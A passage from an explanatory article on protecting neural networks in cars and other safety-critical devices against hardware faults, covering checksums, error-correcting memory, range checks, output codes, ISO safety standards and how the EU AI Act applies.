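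A checksum detects a wrong weight only if the program calculated the column sums before the weight changed. A layer with the weight rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has column sums of 4 and 6. For the inputs 5 and 7, the outputs are 19 and 43, and the check value is 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62, which equals the sum of the outputs. If the weight 4 becomes 5, the second output rises to 50 and the outputs add up to 69 instead of 62, which reveals the error. But if the program recalculates the column sums from the damaged weights, they are 4 and 7, so the check value is also 69 and the test misses the error.

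Lu and colleagues' equations could also show which weight is wrong. But the researchers concede that solving these equations can take more computation than decoding an ordinary binary code, and they report no running times, so it is unclear whether the car could finish the repair between two images.

When a multiplication goes wrong, the stored weights are still correct, so SECDED has nothing to repair. The checksum detects the error if it is larger than normal rounding error, and the processor can then correct the result or repeat the calculation. If the multiplier is permanently damaged, the processor has to repeat the calculation on a different circuit. A range check helps only if the error pushes an activation above its limit.

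On a dark, wet night, a camera may produce such a noisy image that the network fails to detect a pedestrian. The electronics are working correctly, so the checksums match, and three chips running the same network would all make the same mistake. A better camera, training on dark images or another kind of sensor, such as radar, could help. An error-correcting code between the camera and the processor would help only if the noise arose on the cable.

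Output codes, which act on a network's final answer, can improve on one-hot labels only when there are more than three classes. They therefore offer no such improvement to a network that decides only between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", but could help if it also distinguished cyclists, cars and animals. Detectors usually also report each object's position, which a code for class labels does not protect.

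An attacker can also alter the scene itself, for example by wearing a jacket with a pattern that makes the network fail to detect people. The hardware still works correctly, so memory codes and checksums cannot reveal the problem. Adversarial training may make the attack harder, and radar does not depend on the printed pattern. Coded labels are a doubtful defence because they have performed poorly under adaptive attacks.

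### How safety standards divide these failures

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a standard on hazards from malfunctioning electronics, which sets targets for random hardware faults in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT, the target for the strictest of the standard's four safety levels, ASIL D. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, this limit would allow one dangerous failure every 100 days on average.

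ISO 26262 also sets targets for the share of the hardware's failure rate that is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. At ASIL D, this share must be at least 99% for faults that could cause danger on their own and at least 90% for latent faults, which stay hidden and become dangerous only in combination with another fault. A defect in a SECDED decoder can be a latent fault, since it may do no harm until a bit flips.

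Chen and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how much a range check helps in meeting a 10 FIT target, assuming every wrong answer is dangerous. If 14.92% of processor faults lead to a wrong answer, as they did without the check, the processor may have at most 67 faults per billion hours. If only 0.44% do, as with the check, it may have about 2,270. A real safety analysis would also have to include the last layer, the control circuits and the memory.

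ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a system is not good enough for the situation it meets, such as the noisy night image. Such errors can be far more frequent than hardware failures. At 33 milliseconds per image, the detector processes about 109,000 images an hour. If every image contained a pedestrian and the network overlooked one in a million, it would miss one about every nine hours. One missed image is rarely dangerous by itself, but 10 FIT corresponds to one failure in 100 million hours. Even perfect protection against hardware faults would therefore not prevent most of the detector's mistakes.

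*Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It explains how a manufacturer can build an argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. It doesn't set detailed requirements for every product because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. ISO already lists the document for revision.

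In such an argument, a memory code is evidence about random hardware faults, but not about whether the network recognises pedestrians at night. The patterned jacket exploits a weakness of the network but also involves an attacker, and vehicle cybersecurity has a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical limits and does not prescribe error-correcting codes.

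These requirements do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

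A high-risk system that is already on the market before its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The pedestrian detector is an exception, because the laws on motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Act generally applies only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112, so Article 15 does not bind the carmaker directly. Some provisions in Articles 102 to 112 require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules for vehicles.

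The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to Section B. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the corresponding requirements into machinery law, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the requirements into account in its aviation rules. An error-correcting code in a medical device may therefore help to satisfy Article 15 directly, but in a car, an aircraft or an industrial robot it would have to satisfy the rules for that sector.

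### Products and prototypes

Error-correcting memory is an established technology that manufacturers already sell for safety-critical uses. Infineon's AURIX microcontrollers for cars, for example, combine it with pairs of processor cores that run the same program so that the chip can compare their results. Error-correcting memory protects a neural network's weights as it does any other data, without adding a code to the network itself.

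Checksums on a network's own calculations are also in regular use, though in ByteDance's training clusters rather than in a vehicle or medical device. A false alarm or missed fault in a training cluster can waste computing time or damage a model, but it does not immediately endanger anyone.

The parity code is at an earlier stage. Washington University in St. Louis describes it as a proof of concept, with possible applications in self-driving vehicles, phones, sensors and healthcare devices. The university's licensing page lists no product that contains the code.

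Lu and colleagues designed their method with robots in harsh environments in mind, such as Mars rovers and machines that work near radioactive material. These robots are hard to repair, so a method that restores damaged weights without outside help would be useful. But the researchers only simulated the errors, and did not expose a chip to radiation or run the method on a robot.

Chen and colleagues came somewhat closer to a real application by testing range checks on steering models that companies had developed for cars, with images from a real drive. But they too introduced the faults in software, and range checks are an alternative to coding. Coded networks may be in use without a public record, because chipmakers don't always publish the details of their safety mechanisms. The published work on coded labels, coded neurons and equations on the weights consists of proofs, simulations and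 laboratory tests, which don't show how these methods would perform in a certified product.
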